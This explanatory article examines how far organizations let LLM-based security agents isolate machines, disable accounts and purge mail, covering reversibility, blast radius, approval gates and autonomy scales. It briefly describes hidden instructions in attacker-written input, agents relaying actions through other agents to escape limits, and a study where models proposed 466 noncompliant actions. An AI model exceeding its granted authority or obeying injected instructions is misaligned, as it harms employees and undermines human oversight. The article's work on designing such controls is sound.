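# How Much Response Authority to Delegate to Autonomous Security Agents

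## What a response action is and what it means to delegate one

A response action is a change that a person or program makes to a live computer system to stop or limit an attack. Examples include cutting a laptop off from the network, disabling an employee's account, and setting a firewall to refuse traffic from a particular address. Reading logs and writing up an incident are not response actions, because they don't change the system.

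Security software can make many of these changes without asking anyone, and some of it now runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An organization that switches this on delegates part of its response by deciding in advance that certain changes may go through without a person choosing them at the time. Written rules for AI lag behind its use. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to granting AI agents such permissions, cites a 2026 survey by the training institute SANS in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy. Those figures cover every security use, including drafting reports, so they are only weak evidence of how many organizations let AI change live systems.

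### One alert at 2 a.m.

Response actions are used in situations like this invented but ordinary one. At 2 a.m., a program on an accounts clerk's computer copies the login credentials in the machine's memory. A few minutes later, the clerk's account, which has never been active at night, logs in to a file server.

The first record of this comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that reports suspicious behavior and can isolate the machine, stop programs or quarantine files. Its alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. An organization may staff its own SOC or hire one. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organizations, describes analysts who study the alerts, engineers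 who maintain the detection and response tools, and a manager or chief information security officer (CISO) over them. At 2 a.m., the only one of these people available may be an on-call analyst.

Triage comes next. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has happened, then an estimate of its severity and urgency. Most alerts never reach this stage. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey finding that SOC teams face 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them. In the clerk's case, the analyst wants to know whether the IT department runs the program on purpose, whether the clerk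 is working late, and what the file server holds.

Then a person or a program has to decide whether to isolate the computer, disable the account, do both, or hold off. Some organizations hold off deliberately and steer the intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the delay to reach other systems, and they want organizations to discuss this approach with their legal department first.

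The analyst can carry out the decision by hand from the EDR console or leave it to a playbook. A playbook is a fixed sequence of response steps, written in advance, that security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can run unattended. A playbook for this alert might isolate any workstation on which EDR reports credential theft, disable the user's account, open a ticket and page whoever is on call. It would treat a clerk and the chief executive the same way unless its author had included a rule to distinguish them. *AgentSOC* (2026), which proposes a more flexible system, makes roughly this criticism when it argues that static playbooks have difficulty distinguishing high-impact steps from low-impact ones.

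A security agent is software that uses a language model to investigate alerts and choose response actions itself, so it can respond to situations nobody specifically foresaw. According to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), such an agent can summarize the cause of an incident, propose containment and, if someone has connected it to the response system, trigger the containment directly. Whoever makes that connection delegates the response to the agent. With the clerk's alert, an agent might look up past logins, check for planned IT work on the machine, and decide to isolate the computer but leave the account alone. Agents that can act directly are already on sale. In *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), SecurityInfoWatch reported the July release of one that contains high-confidence threats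 to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself.

Whoever decides on them, isolating the computer and disabling the account are forms of containment, meaning response actions that stop an attack from spreading. The isolated computer can no longer reach the file server, and the intruder can't use the clerk's password to log in from somewhere else. Nelson and colleagues class disabling breached accounts as eradication, the clean-up stage that also includes deleting malware, but while an intruder is still active, it also contains the attack. Recovery can usually wait until morning, when technicians rebuild the computer, give the clerk a new password, and confirm that everything works before they reconnect the machine.

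### Authority, autonomy and the person who checks

Organizations have long had to decide who may disconnect a machine from the network. According to the NIST guide, an incident response policy normally states which roles have the authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leadership may reserve the biggest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, and a contract should specify what an outside provider may do on the organization's behalf. An organization can also delegate authority to software, but doing so means setting two things separately.

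Authority is what an agent may do, and autonomy is how independently it may do it. An agent that can isolate any computer in the company, but must wait for an analyst to approve each action, has wide authority and little autonomy. An agent that reads logs around the clock without supervision has little authority and a lot of autonomy. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four classes by agency and human oversight together. In a reply also titled *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Kenhuangus objected that this blurs the distinction between two such agents, making it hard for organizations to extend one kind of permission without changing the other. Authority and autonomy are often blurred in this way. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a research survey, defines incident response automation as "autonomous or semi-autonomous execution of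 defensive actions", and much of the disagreement about delegation is over what "semi-autonomous" should cover.

Limits on authority also need to be enforced by something other than the model itself. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), models from two providers drafted response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC. A separate rule-checking program then removed 466 actions that needed approval and did not comply with the policy, without reducing how many baseline tasks the plans covered. The study covers one SOC, and the models only drafted plans, but 466 violations is a lot for a system that someone might later connect to live controls. Several designs therefore put the limit in ordinary software. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* lets the model pick only from a closed list of intentions, which another program turns into commands and checks argument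 by argument. In *PocketAgents* (2026), the agents investigate and file structured reports, and a settings file determines what a report may request.

An agent's autonomy depends on when a person oversees its actions. The person can approve an action before it happens (in the loop), stop it while it runs (on the loop), or audit it afterwards (out of the loop). These are the field's terms, as used by Mohsin and colleagues. Published scales of autonomy divide these positions further into numbered levels.

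An approval gate makes an action wait until a person permits it. The agent prepares to isolate the clerk's computer, pages the analyst, and changes nothing until the analyst agrees. This protects the clerk from a mistake if the analyst actually reviews the action. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that when the tool works, people begin to trust it, and at some point they skip the review, "and then they skip it again and again."

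Under the second arrangement, the agent isolates the computer immediately while a person watches and can stop it. A single isolation happens almost too quickly to interrupt. In test runs of *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another experimental agent, a full response took just over six seconds, and the language model spent most of that time writing its account of the incident. A supervisor can't read along at that speed, so in practice they can only reverse the action quickly afterward. The ability to stop the agent is more useful when an action happens in stages, such as when the agent is working through forty accounts and someone stops it at the sixth.

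With auditing afterwards, the analyst finds the isolation in the log the next morning. This takes little effort and can reveal a pattern of mistakes over weeks, but it doesn't help a clerk whose machine was isolated for no reason. An organization can choose different kinds of oversight for different actions. *SENTINEL-RL* lets reversible containment run once a second agent has checked it, and holds irreversible network changes for a human operator.

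### Decades of automatic blocking

Security software took response actions by itself long before language models. Antivirus programs have long quarantined infected files automatically. NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems*, published in 2001, describes products that could break an attacker's connection, reconfigure routers and firewalls to block the attacker's apparent address and, in extreme situations, cut every connection through a given network interface. Many commercial products of the time left all action to the people who read the alarms. NIST worried most about striking back at the attacker's own machines. It called for human control over such counterattacks, partly because attackers often use false addresses and a counterattack could damage innocent sites.

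Six years later, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) explained that an intrusion prevention system differs from an intrusion detection system in that it also tries to stop what it detects. It might end the session, block the offending account, or remove an infected attachment from an email and deliver the rest. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) noted that administrators could usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert. Choosing which actions to delegate was therefore already a routine settings decision in 2007.

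The 2025 NIST guide suggests automatic containment for some cases, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. It grades this as a "consideration", something an organization should think about doing. It gives the stronger grade of "recommendation" to letting human handlers choose containment actions, either instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them.

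It is settled that software may sometimes act alone. The open questions are which actions to delegate, to what kind of software, and within what limits. An intrusion prevention system that drops a connection because it matches a known pattern affects one connection, and an engineer can look up the pattern. An agent that disables accounts can stop people from working, and it selects that action through a chain of reasoning that nobody wrote down beforehand.

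### Two ways to be wrong

An automatic responder can act against a system or person that had no part in an attack, an error known as false containment. It can also act too late against a real attack. People interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared both errors. A SOC manager worried about a model "isolating a critical server", and an analyst worried about a mishandled incident "leaving attackers active in the network". At the manager's company, a model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at that hour look much like data theft. If that model had had the authority to isolate systems, with no gate, it could have cut off the backup system during a backup.

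Scarfone and Mell explain that a security system can't eliminate both false positives (harmless activity that it flags as malicious) and false negatives (attacks that it misses), and that reducing one usually increases the other. Many organizations choose more false positives, which makes sense when each one takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted language models to favor false positives too, and one of them made this conditional on "leaving the final verification to humans". If no human verifies the alert before the system acts, that preference needs a new justification, because each false positive then disconnects a machine or locks out an employee.

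Whether the software should act at once depends on the chance that the alert is real (*p*), the damage a real intruder does while the software waits for a person (*D*), and the harm done by containing an uncompromised system (*C*). Acting at once is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*). Suppose, with made-up figures, that wrongly isolating the clerk's computer does 1 unit of harm and waiting during a real intrusion does 20. Then the software should act if the chance that the alert is real is above about 5%. If the same alert concerns a payroll server whose wrongful isolation does 500 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 96%. *D* counts only the harm done during the wait, so it shrinks when the analyst responds quickly and grows when the attacker moves quickly.

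Practitioners disagree about these quantities, often without saying which one they mean. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", while another thought automated response too risky altogether. They may have had different accounts in mind. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026. Models have improved a great deal since the early interviews, so opinions on how often a model is right are probably out of date, but the harm from locking out the wrong person has changed much less.

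The formula also leaves out who bears each cost. A CISO in the same study asked who is responsible when a model makes a mistake: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO? The vendor?" *SENTINEL-RL* lists five things security chiefs ask about before they authorize an agent: the cost of false positives, whether they can reverse its actions, whether they can test containment safely first, audit requirements, and when a person must step in.

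Real events and products bear on most of that list. The risk of delegating an action depends on how much damage it can do and how long that damage takes to undo, and scales of autonomy are attempts to turn judgments about that risk into rules. The July 2026 intrusion by an AI agent helps show whether defenders who need approval before acting still have enough time. Microsoft Defender's attack disruption is an example of acting without approval, and a comparison of agents with playbooks helps show how much the kind of software matters. Past outages show how far a mistaken action can reach, and attacks on security automation raise the possibility that an intruder could cause such a mistake on purpose. The 2025 Co-op and Marks and Spencer cases raise the question of who may disconnect a whole business, and Colonial Pipeline raises the question of whether office rules suit industrial plants.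 The Patriot missile batteries of 2003 bear on how useful a human veto is, and Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike bears on who pays. The clerk's employer needs to decide what record an agent should have to show before it may isolate a computer at 2 a.m. without waking anyone.

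## What each response action can break and how it is undone

If an agent isolates the clerk's computer by mistake, the clerk loses some working time and an analyst can reconnect the machine from the same console. Wiping the computer by mistake permanently destroys any file without a backup. The table compares twelve common response actions. The repair times are rough and start when somebody notices the mistake, and noticing it can take longer than repairing it.

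| Action | What it does | What a wrong one breaks | How to undo it, and how long that takes | Evidence it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | Blocks network traffic except the link to the security service | One person's work | Release from the console: minutes | Live connections |
| Isolate a server | Does the same to a machine that others depend on | Every user and application that needs it | Release, then repair whatever failed: minutes to hours | Live connections |
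| Disable a user | Refuses new logins | One person's work | Re-enable: minutes | Almost none |
| Disable a service account | Refuses a program's logins | Backups, scheduled jobs, whole applications | Re-enable, then rerun failed jobs: minutes to hours | Almost none |
| Revoke sessions | Cancels the tokens that keep a user signed in | Unsaved work in web applications | User signs in again: minutes | Sessions an analyst could have watched |
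| Block an address or domain | Refuses traffic to or from it | Legitimate sites and customers behind the same address | Remove the block: minutes | Later traffic from the intruder |
| Stop a process | Ends a running program | Unsaved work and the service it provided | Restart: minutes, but its memory never returns | Contents of its memory |
| Quarantine a file | Moves the file to a locked store | Programs that need the file | Restore on each computer: minutes apiece | Memory of any process it stops |
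| Purge mail | Deletes messages from mailboxes | Legitimate correspondence | Recover saved copies: up to hours, or never | The messages, once the copies expire |
| Change a firewall rule | Allows or refuses a kind of traffic | Applications that relied on the old rule | Switch it back: minutes. Rebuild a deleted rule: hours | The deleted rule and its traffic counts |
| Rotate keys | Replaces the credentials programs use | Any program still using the old key | Install a working key everywhere: minutes to hours | Usually none |
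| Wipe a machine | Erases the disk | Every file without a backup | Rebuild and restore: hours to days | Everything on the machine |

### Cutting off machines, accounts and addresses

An isolated computer normally stays connected to the security service, so an analyst can keep investigating it and release it later. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, part of the manual for its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, the analyst can normally release it with one button. But a computer that reaches the internet through a web proxy may not recover from full isolation, and one that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company network, loses its connection to the security service too. For some Windows computers that stop responding, an administrator can download a release script, which works only on that computer and expires after three days, but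 somebody then has to get the script onto a machine with no network. An employee working from home could lose a day to a repair that would otherwise take two minutes.

Isolation leaves the disk and memory alone, so it destroys little evidence directly. However, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) warns that an intruder may have installed a "deadman switch" that wipes evidence when the machine loses its network connection. An analyst can reduce that risk by collecting what Microsoft calls an investigation package before isolating the machine. The package includes the security log and lists of running processes and open connections.

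Disabling an account may not lock an intruder out immediately. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, issues access tokens that let applications accept a user without asking for the password again. By default, these tokens last an hour. Revoking the user's sessions prevents renewal, but a token already issued may keep working until it expires. Many web applications also issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft can't directly cancel. Even if an agent disables an account within a second, the intruder may therefore keep using some applications for an hour or more. This delay reduces the benefit of letting the agent act without waiting for a person.

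A wrongly disabled user can usually work again within minutes, but a full lockout takes longer to reverse. When a compromised account exists both on a company's own servers and in Entra ID, Microsoft advises administrators to disable it in both places, reset the password twice, revoke the user's sessions and disable the user's devices. The second reset protects against an intruder reusing a stolen hash of the old password. If the account wasn't compromised, someone has to give the employee a new password and re-enable each device.

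A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so disabling one by mistake is harder to notice. An employee who can't log in calls the help desk, but a backup job that can't log in may fail unnoticed every night until someone needs the backup. Re-enabling the account is as easy as re-enabling a user's, but it doesn't recover the missed backups.

Blocking an IP address can affect the wrong party because an address doesn't reliably identify one party. Unrelated websites often share an address, and addresses on an office network move from one device to another. Microsoft's software displays a warning when an analyst is about to contain a device that shares its address with another device. It displays a different warning when the target is network equipment, such as the router that connects an office to other networks. A firewall rule can cover many addresses and applications, so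 a wrong change to a rule may break programs that the person making the change didn't know about.

### Removing processes, files, mail and keys

When a program stops, the contents of its memory disappear. Brezinski and Killalea rank evidence by how quickly it vanishes, starting with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the tables of running processes and network connections, then temporary files, and then the disk. They advise investigators to collect evidence in that order and to finish collecting it before shutting a machine down. An agent that stops a malicious program within a second destroys evidence near the top of that list, possibly including the intruder's commands or an encryption key.

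Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* explains that quarantining a file in Defender also stops the running program and deletes persistent data such as registry keys, which are Windows settings that malware can use to restart itself. One request can cover up to 1,000 computers. To restore the file, an administrator runs a command on each computer. If each restore took two minutes, a made-up figure, one person would need about 33 hours for 1,000 computers, though a script would shorten that. The command also restores every other file that the same kind of custom block quarantined on that computer in the previous 30 days, so a hurried undo could put real malware back.

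For email, the most important factor is whether the deletion is soft or hard. A soft delete moves a message to a folder from which the user or an administrator can recover it. A hard delete purges the message, although administrators can still retrieve it through single-item recovery. Microsoft's *Remediate malicious email delivered in Office 365* gives a limit of 200,000 messages per search-based request and warns that the work can take a few hours. A badly written search could remove a lot of legitimate mail before anyone notices. Deleting that mail could also break the law if it is under a legal hold, which requires the company to keep it for a court case. For actions that may violate a legal hold, *G8TED Framework* (Kapoor, 2025), a proposed set of rules for automated response, recommends refusing the action or requiring an explicit exception.

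A company rotates keys when it suspects that an intruder has copied them. Deleting the old key before every program has the new one can cause an outage. On March 21, 2025, engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare installed new credentials on a development copy of its storage gateway instead of the live one, then deleted the old credentials. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to the storage service and about 35% of reads failed. No attack was under way and no agent was involved, but an agent rotating keys during an intrusion could make the same mistake under more time pressure.

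A wipe cannot be undone, and Microsoft states that nobody can recover the data on the device afterward. Wiping also ends any investigation of that machine, while NIST advises responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate thoroughly. NIST acknowledges that most malware incidents never reach a court, but evidence can also help a team learn how the intruder got in. Without knowing that, the team may rebuild the computer with the same vulnerability.

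### Five classes of action and the undo test

The Security Autonomy Matrix sorts an AI agent's actions into five classes:

- **Read** covers looking at data such as logs and mailboxes. A wrong read changes nothing, though it can expose private information.
- **Write** covers changes that the agent can reverse by itself.
- **Send** covers messages to anyone outside the team that runs the agent. Nobody can unsend a warning to a customer about a breach that didn't happen.
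- **Spend** covers committing money, credits or cloud capacity, such as renting replacement servers during an attack.
- **Delete** covers removing something, or destroying a state that comes back only from a saved copy or by building it again.

Most response actions are writes or deletes. Such an action is a write if the agent could reverse every change the action makes inside the system it acts on. The agent must be able to do this in that same system, with the authority it already has and without a copy that someone saved earlier. If even one change can't be reversed this way, the action is a delete.

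Isolation passes this test because it changes only the computer's network access, which the agent can switch back on. Stopping a process fails because whatever the program held in memory is lost, even if the agent can restart the program. Quarantining a file also fails because the file can be restored only from the quarantine store, which doesn't keep it forever. Microsoft's *Stop and quarantine file API*, the manual for programs that trigger quarantine, describes the action as stopping a file and deleting it.

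An action's class ignores safeguards, even a working quarantine store, because otherwise a team could relabel a dangerous deletion as a harmless write by adding a backup. The label would then be wrong if the backup failed. Backups fail in predictable ways. For example, Microsoft's *Manage quarantined messages and files as an admin* explains that the system deletes quarantined messages when their retention period ends, after which nobody can recover them.

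Lists of countermeasures from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, provide a rough check on the test. The *Evict* list has 19 techniques for removing an intruder, and another list has 12 for restoring what a response or an attack took away. Unlocking an account directly reverses locking it, while restoring a file or an email requires a copy. None of the 12 techniques recovers the memory of a stopped process.

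However, the classes are a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. Revoking a session is technically a delete, since the old session can't be restored, but the user only has to sign in again. Isolating an online shop's database is a write, but an hour of isolation could cost the shop an hour of sales that reconnecting the database wouldn't recover. If an organization let its agents perform every write but no deletes on their own, they could take the more dangerous action, isolating the database, but couldn't revoke a session.

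### Why the target matters

The missing measure is blast radius, which is how much a mistaken action could disrupt, from one user to the whole organization. It depends far more on the target than on the action.

If an agent isolates a laptop, one person stops working. If it fully isolates a company's only domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network, employees may be unable to log in to their computers, shared files or business applications. The analyst who needs to reverse the action might be among them. Both cases use the same command and the same undo button. Isolating a server that runs many virtual computers falls between these extremes. Microsoft notes that isolating a machine running Hyper-V, its virtualization software, cuts off all the virtual computers on it, so an agent that counted this as one isolated server would underestimate the damage.

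A routine response action can cause an outage if it hits the wrong target. On February 6, 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a complaint about a phishing site stored on the company's service. The employee tried to take down the site but instead disabled the gateway through which all customers reached their stored data, and every operation failed for 59 minutes. Cloudflare blamed human error and insufficient checks. Requiring human approval wouldn't necessarily have prevented the outage, since an employee was already reviewing the case, but a software block on disabling the gateway probably would have.

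Blast radius also affects reversibility, which means whether someone can undo an action faster than its damage spreads. A clerk can do without a computer for ten minutes with little harm, but a shop that loses its payment server for ten minutes could turn away hundreds of customers. Reversibility also depends on who has permission to undo the action. Microsoft requires a Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in an organization, to undo one kind of user containment, and advises companies to give that role to few people. If an agent locks an account at 2 a.m. and the only person who can unlock it is asleep, the account stays locked at least until that person wakes up.

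### Making an action easier to undo

An organization can often replace a risky action with one that does nearly the same job and is easier to reverse. For example, Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* describes a system that groups emails containing the same malicious file or link and can remove a group without approval. The only automatic removal it offers is soft deletion, so messages deleted by mistake can be recovered. It leaves groups of more than 10,000 messages for a person to review, which keeps a mistake from reaching too many mailboxes. Recovery still depends on each mailbox's retention settings, so a company that shortens retention to save storage also has less time to correct the agent's mistakes.

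Other actions have similar substitutes. An agent can suspend a process instead of ending it, which keeps the process's memory intact. It can disable a firewall rule and leave an engineer to delete it after a few weeks without problems. When rotating keys, it can disable the old key and delete it only after nothing has tried to use it for a while. If Cloudflare's engineers had done that in March, they could have re-enabled the old credentials. Microsoft's software can block particular ports and directions of traffic on a domain controller, which hinders an intruder while letting the server keep working.

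An expiry time limits how long an unnoticed mistake can do harm. NIST suggests considering duration when choosing a containment measure. Its examples include an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours and a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks. If a block ends by itself after four hours, it can't break a supplier's connection for a month. But a real intruder can also wait four hours, so somebody has to review the block before it ends.

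All of these substitutes have drawbacks. Suspending a database cuts off customers just as stopping it does, and an intruder may find a way around a partial block. Any assessment of a substitute has to include how well it still stops the attack.

### When acting without approval costs less

The earlier rule for acting at once was based on the assumption that a person reviewing the action would catch every mistake. Reviewers miss some, so the calculation of when to act at once has to include the mistakes they miss.

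As before, *p* is the chance that the attack is real, *D* is the loss from waiting, and *C* is the loss from a wrong action. A new variable, *r*, is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer would catch.

If the agent acts at once, it loses nothing when the attack is real and loses *C* when it isn't. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the agent asks first, a real attack costs *D* because of the delay. A false alarm costs *C* only when the reviewer misses the mistake, which happens in a share 1 − *r* of cases. The expected cost of asking is therefore *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*. Mistakes that the reviewer would miss cost the same either way, so they cancel out. Acting at once is cheaper when

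*pD* > (1 − *p*)*rC*

A reviewer who approves everything has an *r* of zero, and waiting for that person only gives the intruder more time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance the attack is real, that waiting for review during a real attack costs $200,000, and that a reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions. The expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × $200,000, or $180,000. If wrongly isolating a workstation costs $300, review prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $300, or $24, so the agent should act without asking. If wrongly isolating a server costs $3 million, review prevents an expected loss of $240,000, which is more than the expected cost of waiting, so the agent should ask the reviewer first.

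The server decision is close, so other changes could reverse it. If the reviewer caught fewer than 60% of mistakes, acting at once would be cheaper. If a partial block stopped the attack equally well and a mistaken block cost $1 million, the reviewer would prevent an expected loss of only $80,000, so the agent should apply the block without asking.

The rule treats each action separately, so it fails when errors are correlated. Suppose a faulty update makes the detector flag 400 workstations at once. At $300 each, the mistake should cost $120,000, but the real cost could be much higher because colleagues can cover for one absent clerk but not for an entire department, and the help desk would have to help 400 people at once. Limiting how many computers the agent may isolate before it has to ask would contain this kind of error, even when the rule allows each isolation.

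Attackers can also provoke an action. An intruder who knows that signs of credential theft lead to isolation could plant those signs on a payroll server. An attack would really be happening, so the alert would be correct in that sense, and a high *p* would not stop the agent from isolating the server and causing the outage the intruder wanted. Kapoor's default policy is to refuse an action when someone may have tampered with the information behind it.

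It is also hard to estimate *p*. Microsoft reports that at least 99% of the detections behind its automatic containment are correct, based on data from live use. With *p* at 0.99, acting at once becomes the cheaper choice for the server, because waiting costs an expected $198,000 and the reviewer prevents only $24,000 of losses. But a figure drawn from many customers may not hold for one company's servers, which run unusual software and produce unusual alerts. Microsoft supports automatic isolation only on workstations. A company that has seen 20 such alerts on its servers, two of them false, can't tell whether its own *p* is 90% or 95%, and the right decision depends on which it is, because the break-even point is about 92%. For the workstation, the uncertainty hardly matters, because acting at once is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 0.12%.

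## The Security Autonomy Matrix and other scales of autonomy

The rule for acting without approval covers one action at a time and relies on estimates that are often rough. A company also has to decide in advance which actions an agent may take without approval, record those decisions where engineers can turn them into software settings, and name someone responsible for them. The Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for doing this. It has one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent could make mistakes that are damaging or hard to reverse. The security team fills in a row even when a person approves everything the agent does.

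### Five levels and five decisions

The matrix uses five levels of autonomy:

- L0, manual: a person does all the work.
- L1, advisory: the agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries out every action.
- L2, supervised: the agent carries out an action after a person approves it.
- L3, conditional: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- L4, independent: the agent acts alone, and a person audits its work afterward.

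The step from L2 to L3 matters most for authority because at L3 the agent starts to act without anyone approving the specific action. An L3 entry therefore has to state its limits, such as "up to five workstations, when a high-confidence detection fires."

The team sets a separate autonomy level for each class of action an agent can take (read, write, send, spend and delete), so the same agent might read logs at L4, isolate computers at L3 and purge mail at L2.

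Those levels are the first of five decisions in each row. The team also records an accountable person, who answers for what the agent does and decides whether it keeps its permissions. The gate is the point where a named person approves, overrides or rolls back an action. Residual risk is the harm that can still happen with the gate in place, and the safeguard that limits it. The reevaluation trigger lists the events that reopen the decision and the row's expiry date.

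The accountable-person column partly answers the CISO's question about who is responsible for a model's mistake. It establishes who is responsible within the company, but it can't make a vendor liable.

### The firewall cleanup row

Firewall rules pile up over the years, and a rule that nobody needs may leave an opening for an intruder. One of the matrix's sample rows, with invented values, covers an agent that clears out stale rules:

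| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Stale firewall rule cleanup, on a monthly schedule |
| Autonomy | Read L4; Write L3 (turns off rules unused for 90 days); Delete L2 |
| Accountable person | Network security lead |
| Gate | An engineer approves each permanent removal |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent could turn off a rule that an application depends on. Every removal starts as a disable, and the old rule stays available |
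| Reevaluation trigger | An outage traced to a cleanup lowers Write to L2; two clean quarters are grounds for raising Delete to L3. The row expires after six months |

The autonomy cell has three entries because the job involves three kinds of action. Under the undo test, turning a rule off is a write, which the agent may do alone here. Removing the rule permanently is a delete, which needs an engineer's agreement. Send and Spend don't appear because nobody sends messages or spends money in this workflow. If engineers emailed application owners before each cleanup and the agent had no part in those emails, the row would include Send L0.

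The network security lead remains accountable even if someone else runs the cleanup every month. The gate covers only permanent removals, so the engineer doesn't have to approve dozens of harmless disables.

The 90-day limit is a weak point. Suppose an accounting system needs a rule only for the year-end close. By April the rule has gone unused for 90 days, so the agent turns it off, and nobody notices until December. By then, the agent may have gained permission to delete rules by itself after two clean quarters, and the rule may be gone. It would be better to exempt rules used for quarterly or annual jobs, but the team would have to know which rules those are.

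Another sample row, for isolating computers, starts at L2. An analyst approves each isolation, and the incident response lead approves isolating any server or any group of more than five workstations. Under that row, the accounts clerk's computer would stay connected until the on-call analyst responded, even though the cost calculation favored isolating a workstation immediately. The matrix includes no method for calculating a level. The team has to weigh blast radius and reversibility, and two careful companies could weigh them differently.

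### Combined actions, unpredictable code and other agents

When a command combines more than one kind of action, the lowest of their levels applies. For example, a command that blocks a supplier's address and emails the supplier is both a write and a send. With Write at L3 and Send at L2, the whole command waits for approval. The email could therefore delay an urgent block, so it makes sense to split such commands where the software permits it.

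A team classifies code by its effects. A script or playbook that reads files, sends email and deletes records needs permission for all three. When nobody can predict what a script will do, the team holds every class of action it could take at L2, and a person inspects and approves each run. This rule most restricts the most promising agents. An agent that writes a new script for an unforeseen attack has to wait for a person to review it, while one that picks from a short list of commands that engineers have already examined can run at L3.

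An agent gains no authority by calling another agent. If it may draft messages but not send them, it also may not pass a draft to another agent to send. Ordinary access controls can miss a violation of this rule, because the mail server receives a valid request from an agent with permission to send. The company has to build a check into the connection between the agents.

The same agent can also have different autonomy levels in different workflows. It might stop processes without approval when restarting stuck services, but need approval to stop a suspicious program whose memory could be evidence. The matrix calls for a separate identity for each workflow, with only that workflow's permissions, and the agent doesn't choose which identity it uses. If the company's software can't enforce these separate levels, the agent runs at the most restrictive one in every workflow.

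A further rule applies when an agent reads material that outsiders wrote, such as incoming email, because it may contain hidden instructions. Any class of action where mistakes would be serious or irreversible then drops to L2 or lower, unless the team tightens the limits instead. Security logs can contain file names and account names that intruders chose, so on a strict reading the rule would cover most agents that investigate intrusions.

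### Trust as a number

Mohsin and colleagues also use five levels, with similar meanings, but they try to derive the level from the task and from how far analysts trust the AI. They define trust (*T*) as

*T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*)

where *E* is how well the AI explains itself, *P* is its past performance and *U* is uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. Autonomy (*A*) is then

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

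where *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk, and the λs are weights between 0 and 1. All the other quantities also run from 0 to 1. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − *A*. An *A* near 0 is Level 0, 0.2 to 0.4 is Level 1, 0.4 to 0.6 is Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 is Level 3, and 0.9 to 1 is Level 4.

In a hypothetical case, isolating a payment server has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 1, and both λs are 0.5. The first bracket is then 0.8. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so an analyst approves the isolation. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.92 and the AI isolates the server without approval. At a trust of 1, every action gets full autonomy, regardless of its risk.

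That puts a lot of weight on *T*, and the definition of *T* favors language models. Suppose the three α weights are equal and an AI gives perfect explanations with no uncertainty, but scores only 0.4 on past performance. Its trust score is still 0.8. Its autonomy on the payment server is then 0.84, which falls in the gap between Level 3 and Level 4. The AI acts without approval at both levels. A model that writes fluently and sounds confident could get most of that trust score without being right very often.

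A smaller problem is that the λs don't have to add up to 1, so a complex, risky task and an untrusted AI can produce an autonomy of −1, which has no meaning. Another is that defining human involvement as 1 − *A* rules out increasing both at once, even though a faster undo button would give analysts more control without reducing the agent's autonomy. The formula works better as a list of things to consider than as a way to calculate a permission. Mohsin and colleagues never use it to calculate one. They assign ranges directly to sample tasks, with 0.8 to 1 for blocking a known malicious address and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability.

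They also match levels to the tiers of analysts in a SOC. Tier 1 analysts, who check new alerts, work with AI at Levels 0 to 2. Tier 2 analysts, who investigate and contain attacks, supervise it at Levels 2 and 3. Tier 3 analysts, who search for hidden intruders and adjust the detection software, work with it at Levels 3 and 4. Tier 4 staff handle policy and audits. The mapping helps a manager plan who supervises what, but it's a poor guide to permissions, because isolating a laptop and isolating a payment server are both Tier 2 work.

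### What the simulated port measured

To try out the framework, Mohsin and colleagues put an AI assistant called CyberAlly into a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. They built it on one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained it on two years of simulated incidents. In exercises with four attackers and ten defenders, the attackers targeted the port's depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and a driverless train.

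With CyberAlly's help, the share of alerts that were false positives fell from 70% to 35%. An investigation took one hour instead of three, and the average time to respond fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. Current models would probably do even better.

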